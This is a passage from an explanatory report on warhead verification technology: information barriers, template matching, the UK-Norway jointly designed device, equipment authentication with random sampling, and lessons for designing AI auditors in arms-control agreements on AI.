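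TRIS is the best-known example. It uses a sodium iodide detector, which distinguishes gamma-ray energies less finely than germanium. This is enough for comparing whole spectra, whereas attribute measurements need high resolution, as Glaser and Schirm (2015), in *Virtual Gamma-ray Spectrometry for Template-Matching Nuclear Warhead Verification*, point out. TRIS subtracts the background radiation and sorts the remaining counts into only 17 energy bands. It then measures the difference between the item and the template with a statistic called reduced chi-square, which in its usual form is approximately:

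χ² = (1/17) × Σ (mᵢ − tᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here mᵢ is the item's count in band i, tᵢ is the template's count, and σᵢ is the uncertainty in the difference between them. A result near 1 means the two spectra differ about as much as expected by chance. TRIS confirms the item if the result is below 4, which allows typical differences of up to about two standard deviations. σᵢ includes an extra allowance for normal variation between genuine items, so TRIS does not reject a warhead because its plutonium came from a slightly different batch.

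Sandia had already built a related instrument for use inside the American weapons programme. From 1994, staff at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American warheads, used it to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in closed containers. Pantex was checking its own stock and had good reason to trust its reference items, but a foreign inspector has no such reason. If the template was made from a fake, the machine will approve every copy of the fake and reject the real warheads.

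*Template Measurement Approach*, a Sandia presentation by Tewell (2014), lists two ways to establish a genuine template. The parties could first test the reference item with attribute measurements, but the template would then depend on the method whose weakness it was meant to overcome. They could also measure a warhead that the host's crew removes from a missile. This is more convincing, because a state that put fakes on its missiles would weaken its own deterrent. However, inspectors would need access to a military base and would need to watch the warhead continuously until it was measured.

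In another approach, suggested by an American government study of 1996–97 that Anderson and colleagues summarise, the host would assemble objects that it declared to be of the same type, and the inspector would choose a few of them. A computer would check that their spectra were sufficiently alike and store the average, without showing the data to either side. This would catch a host that mixed a few fakes with real warheads, but not one that presented only identical fakes.

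The template must be stored for as long as the agreement lasts, in a way that prevents the inspector from reading it and the host from replacing it. To guard against replacement, TRIS signs the template cryptographically. The host and inspector each supply a random number, and the machine combines the two to create a signing key that neither side can work out alone. The key disappears when the power goes off. At each later inspection, the machine checks the signature before it compares anything. A signature does not hide the template's contents, so the American study recommended storing the template under two locks, one for each side.

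### CIVET and TRIS in use

Brookhaven built a prototype of Sastre's CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) in the early 1990s. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a germanium detector connected to a single custom-made circuit board, which the engineers kept simple so that others could examine it. The inspector saw only "go" or "no go". All the machine's memory was on four removable cards. The first held the program. The inspector supplied the second, which held check data for every word of the program, and the machine stopped if a word did not match. The host controlled the third, which held the template, but the machine could read it only with decryption data from the inspector's card. The fourth was working memory, which lost its contents when the power went off.

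Sastre also proposed that the host control the machine before the measurement, so that it could search for hidden transmitters, and that the inspector take it home afterwards to check for tampering before accepting the result. He reasoned that a leaked design secret is lost immediately and permanently, while a false result discovered a few days later does limited damage. The roles would reverse when the machine was next used to inspect the other country, which gave both sides a reason to keep it trustworthy. The scheme works only if the host's search convinces it that the machine will retain nothing from the measurement, because the inspector then takes the machine away.

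*Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* reports that CIVET measured warheads and their components in several American exercises and demonstrations. Sandia tested a forerunner of TRIS at Los Alamos and Pantex in 1997. Tewell summarises a template-matching demonstration at Pantex with CIVET, the TRIS forerunner and a third instrument, which recorded neutrons and gamma rays together. The three instruments could clearly distinguish different types of weapon and component, but identifying an individual item was very difficult. A template can therefore confirm that an object is of the declared type, but inspectors would still need seals or tags to stop the host presenting the same warhead twice. Tewell adds that determining how tight the tolerance could be would require measuring a large number of similar and dissimilar items.

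These were American machines measuring American weapons, so the results are more informative about the physics than about whether an adversary would trust the equipment. Russian specialists later studied CIVET's design and considered how someone might cheat by disguising a memory chip as an ordinary capacitor, irradiating the object through a wall, or hiding an instruction in the software to approve any object that carried a particular radioactive label. No enclosure would stop the last method, because the label's signal enters through the detector along with the legitimate measurement. According to Weber, Strother and colleagues, in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, the TRIS electronics that sorted gamma-ray pulses sat outside the protected case, a weakness that Sandia tried to correct in a later version.

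### The Trilateral Initiative and AVNG

Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, launched the Trilateral Initiative in September 1996 to put surplus American and Russian weapons material under permanent inspection. Under existing arrangements, the two countries could withdraw the material from inspection at any time, and the agency's normal measurements would have revealed weapon secrets.

Cliff and colleagues describe four options that the parties considered:

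1. accept only material that the host had already processed to remove its secrets;
2. accept secret forms of material without trying to establish that they came from weapons;
3. confirm that items were warheads or warhead components;
4. start monitoring when warheads came off their missiles.

The parties chose the second option. Processing everything beforehand would have been slow and expensive, and the more ambitious options seemed too great a security risk. The three attributes suit this choice because they establish that a container holds a substantial amount of weapons-grade plutonium without establishing anything about its shape or history. The parties did no particular work on uranium.

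American engineers built a first prototype and demonstrated it at Los Alamos in June 1999. A second prototype, demonstrated in the summer of 2000, measured six attributes. The second demonstration was not formally part of the Initiative, but many of the same specialists took part. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* records that the Russian visitors chose a sample of plutonium oxide for a repeat measurement, saw the watchdog shut the system down, and then examined the equipment up close.

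The Russian nuclear laboratory VNIIEF built AVNG at Sarov with American funding and demonstrated it in June 2009, nearly seven years after the Initiative had ended. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) reports that the American observers had to stay in a conference room outside the secure area. They followed the measurements by telephone in the mornings and watched video recordings in the afternoons. To check that the recordings were genuine, they gave the Russians unpredictable objects each day, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in the video. They also asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera, and at one point chose which plutonium sample would be measured next.

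The machine gave the correct pattern of lamps every time. A 3.5-kilogram sample of weapons-grade plutonium turned all three green. The operators also tried an "imitator", which gave off neutrons and a wide range of gamma rays but contained no plutonium. Grooves in the containers marked their contents as not secret. On the third day the operators filled in the groove on one container, so the machine treated the sample as secret and measured it in secure mode. They then opened a door, switched off the power and pressed the emergency button, and the machine shut down as designed.

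The demonstration showed that the barrier and the lamps could work together on real plutonium, but the test was an easy one. The sample measured in secure mode weighed 1 kilogram and was not weapons grade, so it missed both numerical thresholds by a wide margin. A fourth sample, with 2 kilograms of plutonium at a ratio of 0.10, was almost exactly at both thresholds, but Kondratov and colleagues do not list it among the demonstration's measurements. No weapon component went into the machine, and neither side was trying to cheat.

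The Initiative ended in September 2002, after nearly 200 meetings. Its working group reported finding no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the inspections. Cliff and colleagues give mainly political reasons why the Initiative went no further. The United States wanted both countries to submit similar amounts of plutonium in similar forms, but it planned to submit whole weapon cores, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into 2-kilogram balls first. Russia's governor at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement and did not get it. New governments in both countries had other priorities, and a separate 2000 agreement on disposing of plutonium drew attention away from the Initiative.

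The working group's verdict was also too favorable, because the parties had not settled how the agency could trust the equipment. If the IAEA built it, the host states might need up to 18 months to review it. The parties preferred that the states build several copies. The agency would then take one away to examine and seal the rest. The parties also had not decided what to do if the red lamp lit unexpectedly, including how to treat the rest of the stockpile while they investigated. The United Kingdom and Norway later designed a machine together, partly to address the question of trust from the start.

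### Why the question has to be fixed beforehand

Suppose a host wants to hide the exact mass of plutonium in a component, which is 5.1 kilograms. Everybody knows the mass is between 0 and 8 kilograms. The machine releases only a yes or a no, but the inspector may choose a new threshold for each measurement.

| Question | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4 kg? | Yes | 4 to 8 kg |
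| More than 6 kg? | No | 4 to 6 kg |
| More than 5 kg? | Yes | 5 to 6 kg |
| More than 5.5 kg? | No | 5 to 5.5 kg |
| More than 5.25 kg? | No | 5 to 5.25 kg |

Five answers have narrowed the mass to a quarter of a kilogram, or 1/32 of the original range. Each well-chosen question halves what remains, so after n answers:

remaining range = original range ÷ 2ⁿ

If the inspector could change the threshold after each answer, ten answers would give the mass to within 8 grams. With the threshold fixed at 2 kilograms, the inspector would learn from the first answer that the mass was above 2 kilograms and nothing more from the next nine.

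A fixed threshold can still leak information about the true value if the two are close. Radioactive decay is random, so repeated measurements of the same object would then produce a mix of passes and failures, and the proportion would show how far the value was from the threshold. The parties therefore have to limit repeat measurements. They also have to watch for the same type of component appearing at two sites with different thresholds, because the inspector could then learn how its value compares with both. This could have happened under the Trilateral Initiative, because the parties expected to set the mass threshold separately for each inventory.

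### What carries over to an AI auditor

An AI auditor can use the same narrow output, and Auditor in a box already does. Sastre's fixed measuring time is also worth copying, because if a model took longer over suspicious files, the delay would reveal something about them. In some ways an AI auditor is closer to the expert Sastre imagined than to the instrument he proposed instead, since it can read almost anything and the operators can erase its working memory afterwards.

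The fixed numerical criterion is much harder to reproduce in an AI auditor. A plutonium ratio below 0.1 will mean the same thing next year, and engineers can test the machine with samples on either side of the limit. If an agreement forbids military use of an AI model, and the developer's records show that an army used it to plan food deliveries, an auditor told to look for "military use" might report a violation, while one told to look for "use in combat operations" probably would not. An inspector who could change the wording each time could narrow down what the army was doing, just as one who could change the threshold could narrow down a mass.

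Fixing the wording, the model and the number of questions in advance would prevent this, but the parties may still sign the same sentence and expect different verdicts on the food deliveries. Sastre faced a simpler version of this problem. He thought the most delicate part of CIVET would be defining a nuclear warhead precisely enough for a computer, and he acknowledged that his barrier did not help with this. The Trilateral Initiative avoided the problem by asking only about the quantity and quality of plutonium. Negotiators on AI could do something similar where an agreement limits a quantity, such as the computation used in a training run. A conventional program could then compare the figure with the limit, without a language model having to interpret the rule.

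## The UK–Norway Initiative and its jointly designed device

CIVET and TRIS were American machines that another country would have had to examine and decide whether to accept. In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway instead began work on a device that a host and an inspector would design together. The UK-Norway Initiative (2009) explained why in a presentation to diplomats preparing for a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The partners assumed from the start that both sides would trust a device only if they had developed it jointly. They also expected that complex equipment would be hard to authenticate, and that even if specialists succeeded, they would have trouble proving it to non-technical decision-makers. The partners therefore tried to keep the device as simple as possible.

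### Working together without sharing secrets

In 2005, the British government said it was interested in working with other governments on arms control verification. Early in 2007, researchers from four Norwegian laboratories met staff from the British defence ministry and the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes British warheads. VERTIC took part as an independent observer. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the first attempt by a nuclear-armed and a non-nuclear state to collaborate on arms control verification.

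Norway wanted to find out how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify that another country was giving up its nuclear weapons. This matters to nuclear-armed states too, because other countries may not believe in disarmament that only nuclear-armed states can check. The UK and Norway discussed this with twelve non-nuclear states and the United States in London in December 2011. Several delegations thought that an inspection regime would be credible only if non-nuclear states took part, according to the workshop report, *The UK - Norway Initiative*.

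The partners kept within the Non-Proliferation Treaty by working on a fictional case. The "Kingdom of Torland" had ten "Odin class" nuclear bombs left and invited the "Republic of Luvania", which had none, to verify the dismantlement of one of them. The planners assembled Torland's weapons laboratory from parts that any weapons complex might contain, and used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. In the first two exercises Norway played Torland and the UK played the inspectors, so the team hosting the inspection had no real warhead design to reveal.

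### The device

The device consists of a germanium detector, like AVNG's, and a separate electronic unit that analyses the gamma rays, shows a green or a red light and deletes the data. In its later form, it checks that plutonium is present and then applies one test:

amount of plutonium-239 ÷ amount of plutonium-240 > agreed threshold

AVNG tested the inverse ratio, plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, so its limit of 0.1 would be a threshold of 10 here. Plutonium containing 93% plutonium-239 and 6% plutonium-240 would pass that threshold with a ratio of 15.5. Power-reactor plutonium containing 60% and 25% of those isotopes would fail with a ratio of 2.4.

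Unlike AVNG, the device does not measure mass, so a piece of weapons-grade plutonium too small for a bomb could pass. The partners considered adding a mass threshold, but pointed out that inspectors can check only what the host has declared. If Torland did not declare how much plutonium an Odin bomb contained, the inspectors would have no figure to test.

The electronic unit is light, fairly cheap and battery-powered. The engineers built it from standard commercial components in separate modules, mainly so that inspectors could check it. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to replace any module, then take the original away and examine it thoroughly. A host that had tampered with a module would risk the inspector picking that one. After the measurement, the inspector could examine every module except the one that processed the data. Host and inspector can still disagree about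 who should handle the equipment last, but only over that module.

The team also wrote the software twice, once in the programming language Ada and once in assembly code, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Both versions perform the same analysis. Ada is fairly easy for people to read, but a compiler has to translate it into instructions for the processor, so a checker has to trust the compiler or check its output. Assembly code is much closer to the processor's own instructions but much more tedious to read.

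In 2009 the joint design still left out the detector and its supporting electronics. This was a sensible way to begin, but in a real inspection a rigged detector could feed false data to an electronic unit that had not been tampered with.

### From cobalt to plutonium

Each country built a prototype from the shared design. These prototypes tested only for cobalt-60, which is much easier than measuring a ratio of plutonium isotopes. After 2010 the team extended the analysis to plutonium, and in the autumn of 2012 they tested the device at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. Inspectors from Euratom, which runs nuclear safeguards in the European Union, attended. The plutonium samples had a range of isotopic ratios, and each weighed hundreds of grams.

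The team then modified the device to make its results more accurate. In 2014 they tested the new analysis on internationally recognised reference samples. Norway and the United Kingdom reported in 2015 that they had used the results to evaluate how often the device would wrongly pass or fail a sample in a laboratory, but their paper gives no error rates. It describes the device as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection. None of the tests it reports involved a warhead.

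The partners published the algorithm, so others could look for faults. In *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) applied it to spectra that the team had collected during development. They found discrepancies in how it fitted the peaks, and thought that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. Both problems matter because the software calculates the ratio from the sizes of the peaks, which sit on top of the background. A small error could put a sample near the threshold on the wrong side of it. Reistad and colleagues also examined whether someone could cheat by using other radioactive sources to distort the result.

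Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021), in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, tried the algorithm on used reactor fuel, which contains many other radioactive substances. The results agreed well with those of PC-FRAM, an established analysis program. The remaining discrepancies came partly from the other substances and partly from the two programs' use of different regions of the spectrum.

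Reistad had worked on the initiative since its early years, so these criticisms came from inside the partnership. They suggest that joint design prevents deliberate tampering better than it prevents honest mistakes, because two partners can agree on every line of an algorithm and both overlook the background radiation.

### Rehearsing an inspection in 2008 and 2009

The partners also practised managed access, in which a host lets inspectors into a sensitive site while protecting its secrets. In December 2008, the British inspectors toured Torland's mock laboratory and negotiated with their Norwegian hosts over what they could do when they returned. Both teams thought they had settled most questions by the end of the visit, but they soon found many details that still needed agreement, such as whether the inspectors could have floor plans, measure the bomb or photograph one another inside the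 building.

The inspectors returned in June 2009 and followed the dismantlement for several days. They gave up their phones and watches and wrote on numbered notepads, which the hosts checked when the inspectors left. They searched the dismantlement area with radiation detectors and sealed it. After each stage, the jointly designed device checked the container that was supposed to hold the bomb's core. Ordinary detectors then checked that the other containers held nothing radioactive. To stop the hosts from swapping seals, the inspectors added glitter in adhesive, photographed the random pattern, and later compared photographs by flicking between them.

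Some of the problems were mundane. Seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The hosts covered secret tools with shrouds but could not let the inspectors seal them, because the staff needed the tools for the dismantlement. A shroud could also have hidden a shielded container for diverted material. The hosts had too few staff, and at times the inspectors outnumbered them and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

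Even so, both teams reported high confidence that they had met their obligations. The device had shown green all four times the inspectors used it. But a green light confirmed only that the declared type of material was present. Neither the device nor Torland's documents could establish that the object was an Odin bomb in the first place, which the partners call the initialization problem.

The inspectors also called Torland's cooperation exemplary, and this may have affected their judgement. In 2015 the two governments warned that a team that gets to know its hosts may mistake trust in them for confidence in the process. The 2009 exercise looks like an example, since the teams were confident "despite obvious weaknesses" in the technology, the procedures and the host's security.

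### A less helpful host in 2010

The planners held the next exercise in December 2010, in a low-security building on an Atomic Weapons Establishment site, and switched the roles. British staff played the host country, Torland, and Norwegians played the inspectors. Some of the Norwegians had worked in chemical weapons inspections or nuclear safeguards. The planners told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. The initiative's own account, *The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative*, is the most detailed.

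The inspectors wanted to understand a building where Torland would receive and store bombs before they were dismantled, and to work out how to monitor it. They asked for plans of the building to look for routes someone might use to remove material. Torland refused because it regarded the layout as part of the building's physical security. It also refused to let them record the site's position by GPS, watch any transport or learn how the bomb's container was made.

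Torland allowed two visits of at most 75 minutes, with four inspectors each time. It gave explosives and radiation safety as the reason, though short visits by small groups also made security easier. The inspectors lost much of their time changing into protective clothing. They had taken "the facility" to mean the room with the container, whereas Torland meant the whole building, including the changing area. They had also expected the building to be a long-term store, but Torland had set it aside only to support inspections.

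Because Torland supplied all the equipment, the teams tried random sampling of the seals. The inspectors chose two sets from those Torland offered. They took one set away to dismantle and tried to keep the other in sight until Torland's staff put the seals on the container. The sampling was meant to give inspectors a good chance of picking a doctored seal to examine if the host had tampered with them. It worked quite well, although both sides lost sight of the second set at some points on the way to the container.

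The inspectors left without knowing whether there was a route for diverting material. Since they did not know how the container was built, they could not judge how well the seals would protect it or how it would affect a radiation measurement. They also knew too little about the building to rule out that Torland could "spoof" the device (make it show a false result). The detailed account says the inspectors met the visit's objectives with low confidence. The two governments' 2015 paper says more bluntly that nobody developed a suitable inspection strategy. This seems fairer, because the inspectors had come largely to plan future monitoring.

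The partners concluded that a cooperative host makes inspections easier and raises the inspectors' confidence. The exercises are weak evidence for this because the building, the teams and the roles changed along with the host's attitude, and the planners had told the host to be difficult. The 2010 exercise does show that a host can comply with every rule it has agreed to and still leave the inspectors with almost nothing they can use.

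### What the two governments concluded

By 2015 the partners no longer saw verification as mainly a problem of building the right instrument. They recommended that the parties discuss a site at length before anyone visits it, define their terms, and write down each side's rights and duties. They argued that only agreed, unambiguous procedures can reduce the risk that a cooperative host stops cooperating. The host may have to change how its facility normally works, which can take a long time because its safety regulators must consent.

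They also suggested that a host should ask why a piece of information is secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a warhead's design to stay secret, but two states could exchange some information about a building's security arrangements, keep it from everyone else and strengthen their security in other ways to compensate. An exchange of floor plans might have saved the 2010 visit.

The partners recommended a joint specification for equipment that covers the data to collect, the analysis, the hardware, the software, and any limits that the host's safety and security rules impose. A device designed without a particular treaty in mind may be unusable in the building where inspectors need it.

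Reistad reported in *Disarmament Verification*, a presentation on the future of the initiative, that the UK and Norway were exploring a small multilateral collaboration. This became the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, which also includes Sweden and the United States. The Norwegian Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (DSA) dates the partnership's founding to 2015.

In October 2017 the Quad held the LETTERPRESS exercise at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons store in England. The Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018) says the exercise covered the period between a warhead's removal from deployment and its delivery for dismantlement, which earlier collaborations had not addressed. *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019) reports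 that a multinational inspection team succeeded within the exercise and that states with and without nuclear weapons both contributed. A later exercise at Sandia, which DSA described in October 2024, added continuous monitoring of facilities to the individual inspections practised in earlier exercises. The four Quad countries are on friendly terms, and delegates at the 2011 workshop had already cautioned that a real regime might be more hostile than the UK–Norway scenario.

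### What a red light means

The two governments wrote in 2015 that their remaining challenge was to interpret the device's results when it measures unknown items in a working facility. Some invented numbers show why this is hard. Suppose the device wrongly fails 5% of genuine items, and an honest host presents 100 genuine items. The inspectors should expect about five false alarms. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is:

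1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

An honest host is therefore almost certain to see a red light at some point. No sensible host will sign an agreement that treats every red light as a violation, but if inspectors may dismiss red lights as faults, a dishonest host can blame a fault when the item is fake.

Now suppose that one of the 100 items is a fake and that the device shows a red light for 90% of fakes. The inspectors can expect 4.95 red lights from the 99 genuine items and 0.9 from the fake, so the chance that a given red light comes from the fake is about 15%.

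Measuring failed items again reduces false alarms but makes the fake harder to catch. If an item has to fail twice to count as suspicious, the chance that at least one of 100 genuine items does so drops to about 22%, but the probability of catching the fake falls from 90% to 81% because it could pass the second measurement. Repeating the measurement helps only with random errors. If a genuine item fails because its container absorbs too much radiation, it will probably fail every time.

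The parties could instead agree to tolerate a certain number of failures. Ten or more false alarms among 100 genuine items would happen only about 3% of the time, so they might start a wider investigation at ten. But a host that knew this could include two or three fakes and would probably stay below the limit. No rule removes the problem, but the parties can at least choose one before a red light appears and each side has a reason to prefer a different rule. They also need to agree on what happens next, such as which documents the host must produce and whether dismantlement stops in the meantime.

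### Joint design between AI rivals

The same calculation applies to an AI auditor that reads many records. In the weekly check from Auditor in a box, one flagged batch of training text is enough for a "yes". If the model wrongly flagged 1% of innocent batches and the company sent 500 a week, the chance of a false accusation would be over 99% each week, again assuming independent errors. These figures are also invented, but they show that the appeals process matters as much as the model's accuracy. Repeating the check may not help much, since a model that misreads a passage once may well misread it again.

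The argument over "the facility" also has a close counterpart in AI. A "training run" could mean only the final run that produces a model, or also all the experiments before it. If the host and the inspector discover that they disagree only after a disputed verdict, each will favour the reading that suits it. They are more likely to find such differences early if they write the questions and test cases together.

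AI rivals may be less willing to design a device together. Norway and the United Kingdom are allies, Norway was not trying to build a warhead, and the device contained nothing that either needed to keep secret. Two AI developers, or two states, would be competing in the same technology that the auditor uses. If they built a capable auditor together, each might learn how the other trains and tests its models. A host might also have to explain how its training records are organised before the inspector could write sensible questions about them.

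Nuclear rivals did share some design work. *Gamma Ray Measurement Information Barriers for the FMTT Demonstration System* records that American specialists developed their approach to information barriers with members of Russian delegations. *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* describes how American experts also demonstrated a system on a classified plutonium item for Russian specialists in August 2001. The Americans later watched another country's machine, AVNG, at work, but watching a machine involves much less collaboration than designing it together. Rivals have therefore agreed on principles and specifications, while one side still built the machine.

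AI rivals could divide the work in a similar way. They could adopt an existing open-weight model, so that neither had to reveal one, and jointly write only the questions, the limits on the output and the appeals procedure. Each could then assemble its own copy of the auditor, as Norway and the United Kingdom did with their prototypes, and the two could compare verdicts. To test the auditor, they could invent a company, much as the initiative invented Torland, and plant violations in some of its fictional code and logs. They could then measure and publish the auditor's error rates without revealing real secrets, although the rates might differ on real records.

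The simplicity that the UK–Norway engineers wanted would be harder to achieve with a language model. One of those engineers, Chambers, was already exploring a less transparent method for nuclear measurements. In *Use of artificial neural networks in measuring characteristics of shielded plutonium*, Aitkenhead, Owen and Chambers (2012) trained neural networks on over 400 spectra as a possible information barrier. The networks were meant to detect plutonium and estimate its isotopic ratio and age. An inspector can follow a calculation that compares two peaks but cannot easily work out what rule a trained network applies, and language models are far larger than these networks.

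Sharing the design also helps a host that intends to cheat. Someone who knows the plutonium algorithm can look for radioactive sources that confuse it, but still has to obtain them and get them past the inspectors. Joint design would give both sides a reason to believe that an AI auditor contains no hidden switch, but a host with its own copy could rewrite incriminating records and test them privately until the auditor approved them.

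## Proving to both sides that equipment does only what was agreed

Even after the two sides design a device together, each must confirm that the machine in the inspection room follows the design and that nobody has changed it since the last check. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for the country's warheads, defines authentication as requiring that nobody has altered, removed or replaced the equipment and that it gives accurate results at all times. Even a thorough examination is therefore worth little if the host has since had the machine to itself.

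The agency's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* covers trials from 2000 to 2015. The two countries could test equipment on real warheads because a 1958 agreement lets them exchange nuclear secrets, so a leaking instrument would have done little harm. In a 2008 exercise at Burghfield, a British warhead plant, a physicist from an American weapons laboratory did the job of an information barrier by hand. In 2011, American inspectors monitored British hosts as they dismantled a mock weapon containing real fissile material. This exercise included authentication of the equipment. Although the two countries are close allies, the report says the exercise drew attention to an inherent conflict between preserving the host's certification and preserving the inspector's authentication.

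### From design to disposal

The conflict changes over a machine's life. Suppose the host builds ten copies of a small radiation detector with a green and a red lamp, one of which will measure a warhead. The two sides might divide the work as follows.

| Stage | The host certifies that | The inspector authenticates that | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | the machine will be safe near explosives and release only the agreed result | the machine will measure what the agreement requires, and every part has a purpose | No hardware yet; each side keeps a copy of the design |
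| Manufacture | parts and assembly meet its safety and security rules | parts match the design | Host |
| Delivery | nobody added anything on the way | the ten units match the design, by taking some of them apart | Host until the inspector chooses units, then joint |
| Storage | the inspector cannot open the machine alone | the seals are intact and the machine is the same one | Joint, under both sides' seals |
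| Use | only the lamps' result reaches the inspector | the machine gives the right answer for known samples | Host operates it in the inspector's sight |
| Disposal | nothing that leaves contains secret data | the parts it may examine show no tampering | Host keeps the parts that held secret data; inspector takes the rest |

If the inspector supplied the machines, the host would do most of the taking apart.

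At a joint workshop in 2014, British and American specialists considered how to design equipment for certification and authentication from the start. Support grew for doing this through joint development, as the two countries were already doing with a radiation monitor. But a design also has to suit the plant where it will be used. Burghfield and its American counterpart, Pantex, reached different security judgements on proposals such as video surveillance and the choice of electrical power. If one plant requires a battery and another accepts mains power, the engineers have to change the machine and the inspector has to authenticate it again.

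Disposal is harder to agree on. The inspector would most like to take the machine apart after the measurement, because a host that used an altered unit can no longer substitute a clean one, but by then the machine has processed secret data. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, note that an inspector might need such access to have high confidence in the result. They found that in thirty years of research no system had given the inspector that confidence while also satisfying the host. The UK–Norway device narrowed the disagreement to the module that processes the data. Both sides could watch that module being crushed, which would protect the secrets but destroy any evidence of tampering.

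### What ordinary checks can find

An open design lets outsiders look for faults. *Information barrier experimental*, which describes an open-source prototype from Princeton, says that detailed designs of earlier systems were typically unavailable, which made the systems difficult to trust. The Princeton prototype was only partly open, because its public software ran on a commercial board with a proprietary processor and circuit diagram. An American attribute-measuring system from the 2000s ran Windows XP, which few inspectors could have checked line by line. Kütt and Glaser, whose group built the Princeton prototype, conclude that most earlier projects failed to achieve the simplicity their developers praised.

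A functional test shows whether the machine works. The inspector measures a sample whose contents both sides know and checks that the right lamp lights up. Authentication under New START consisted largely of such tests, in which inspectors checked that their neutron detectors responded to a known source. Radioactive sources are awkward to handle, so Hurd worked on replacing them with simulated signals when testing a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture (*FPGA Authentication*, 2014). Simulated signals make it practical to run many more tests, but they bypass the detector, so inspectors would still need some real sources.

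Inspectors can also photograph and X-ray the machine's circuit boards, weigh its parts, and compare the results with the drawings or a copy they trust. For software, they can read out the memory with their own equipment and compare its hash with that of the agreed program. They should not rely on the machine to calculate the hash, because a dishonest programmer could make it display the expected hash. They also have to read all the memory. The first TRIS checked its software cryptographically, but Weber and colleagues report that a programmable logic chip inside it contained data that this check did not cover.

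After a machine passes a check, seals help to show whether anybody has opened it. British and American specialists tried tags with reflective particles, tags read by ultrasound and seals made of optical fibre. They also built tamper-indicating enclosures, which are cases designed to show any attempt to get in, and used versions of them in the 2011 exercise. Afterwards the participants listed these enclosures among the things that needed more work.

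Another approach is to make the detector impossible to copy. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* proposes a detector whose complicated internal structure gives it a unique response to laser light. The response depends on where the beam strikes and at what angle. The inspector holds a list of beam settings and the correct response to each. Later she picks some settings at random, and the host shines the laser accordingly and returns the responses. If they match her list, she accepts that nobody has swapped or modified the detector. She then deletes those settings from the list, so the host gains nothing by saving its answers. The method depends on the physical assumption that any altered or substitute detector would give a wrong response to at least one setting.

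Seals and unclonable detectors preserve the machine's state from the moment the inspector starts using them, including any tampering the host has already done.

### Choosing units at random

Random choice makes it risky for the host to supply a rigged machine in the first place. The host delivers ten units without knowing which ones the inspectors will take apart. Suppose it has altered five of them and the inspectors choose four for destructive examination. There are C(10,4) = 210 ways to choose four units from ten, and only C(5,4) = 5 of these consist entirely of unaltered units. The chance of finding at least one altered unit is therefore:

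1 − C(5,4) / C(10,4) = 1 − 5/210 ≈ 97.6%

If the host altered only one unit, the inspectors would find it just 40% of the time. But they also choose at random which unit will measure the warhead, so the altered unit gets that job only one time in ten. The same calculation for other numbers gives the host's options:

| Altered units among the ten | Chance that the examination finds one | Chance that an altered unit goes undetected and measures the warhead |
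|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 83.3% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 97.6% | 2.0% |

The host's best choice is to alter two units, and even then it is six times as likely to be caught as to succeed. Whether these odds deter the host depends on how much it stands to gain or lose. Cankaya cites a rule from cryptography for opponents who want to cheat without being noticed: they hold back when the chance of detection multiplied by the resulting loss exceeds the expected gain. With one altered unit, the host should hold back if the loss from being caught would be more than a quarter of the gain from a successful deception. Repetition helps the inspector, because a host that slips one altered unit into each of five separate batches has only about an 8% chance of escaping detection every time.

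These figures assume that the examiners always recognise an altered unit when they take it apart. If they recognise it only half the time, their chance of catching a host that altered five units drops from 97.6% to about 71%. If all ten units contain the same rigged chip, comparing them with each other will not reveal it, so the examiners need an independent reference.

The host could also cheat by swapping units after the inspectors have chosen, so both sides have to keep the chosen ones in sight. The British and Norwegian teams lost sight of a set of seals at this stage in 2010. Inspectors who examine the four units alone could falsely claim to have found tampering, so a joint examination would help protect the host.

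### Why testing cannot exclude a hidden switch

A machine with a hidden switch works as agreed until it receives a signal. The signal could be a date, a brief drop in the supply voltage, a code typed on the keypad, or a weak radioactive source on the container. A cheating host leaves the switch off during every test and turns it on when a fake warhead arrives.

If the signal is an eight-digit code, there are 100 million possibilities. To test each one, the inspector has to enter it and measure a fake to see whether the green lamp lights up. At three minutes per measurement, testing them all would take about 570 years. The inspector would also have to know that the signal was a code.

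Statistical testing does not help against a hidden switch either, because the host decides when the errors occur. If a machine gives 300 correct results in a row, a tester can normally be about 95% confident that it makes errors in fewer than 1% of measurements, but only if the tests are typical of later use.

A hidden function could also benefit an inspector, for example by making a lamp flicker in a pattern that encodes the secret spectrum. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) considers both dangers and states that certifying a barrier as free of such functions is "exceedingly difficult, and may never be satisfactorily proven".

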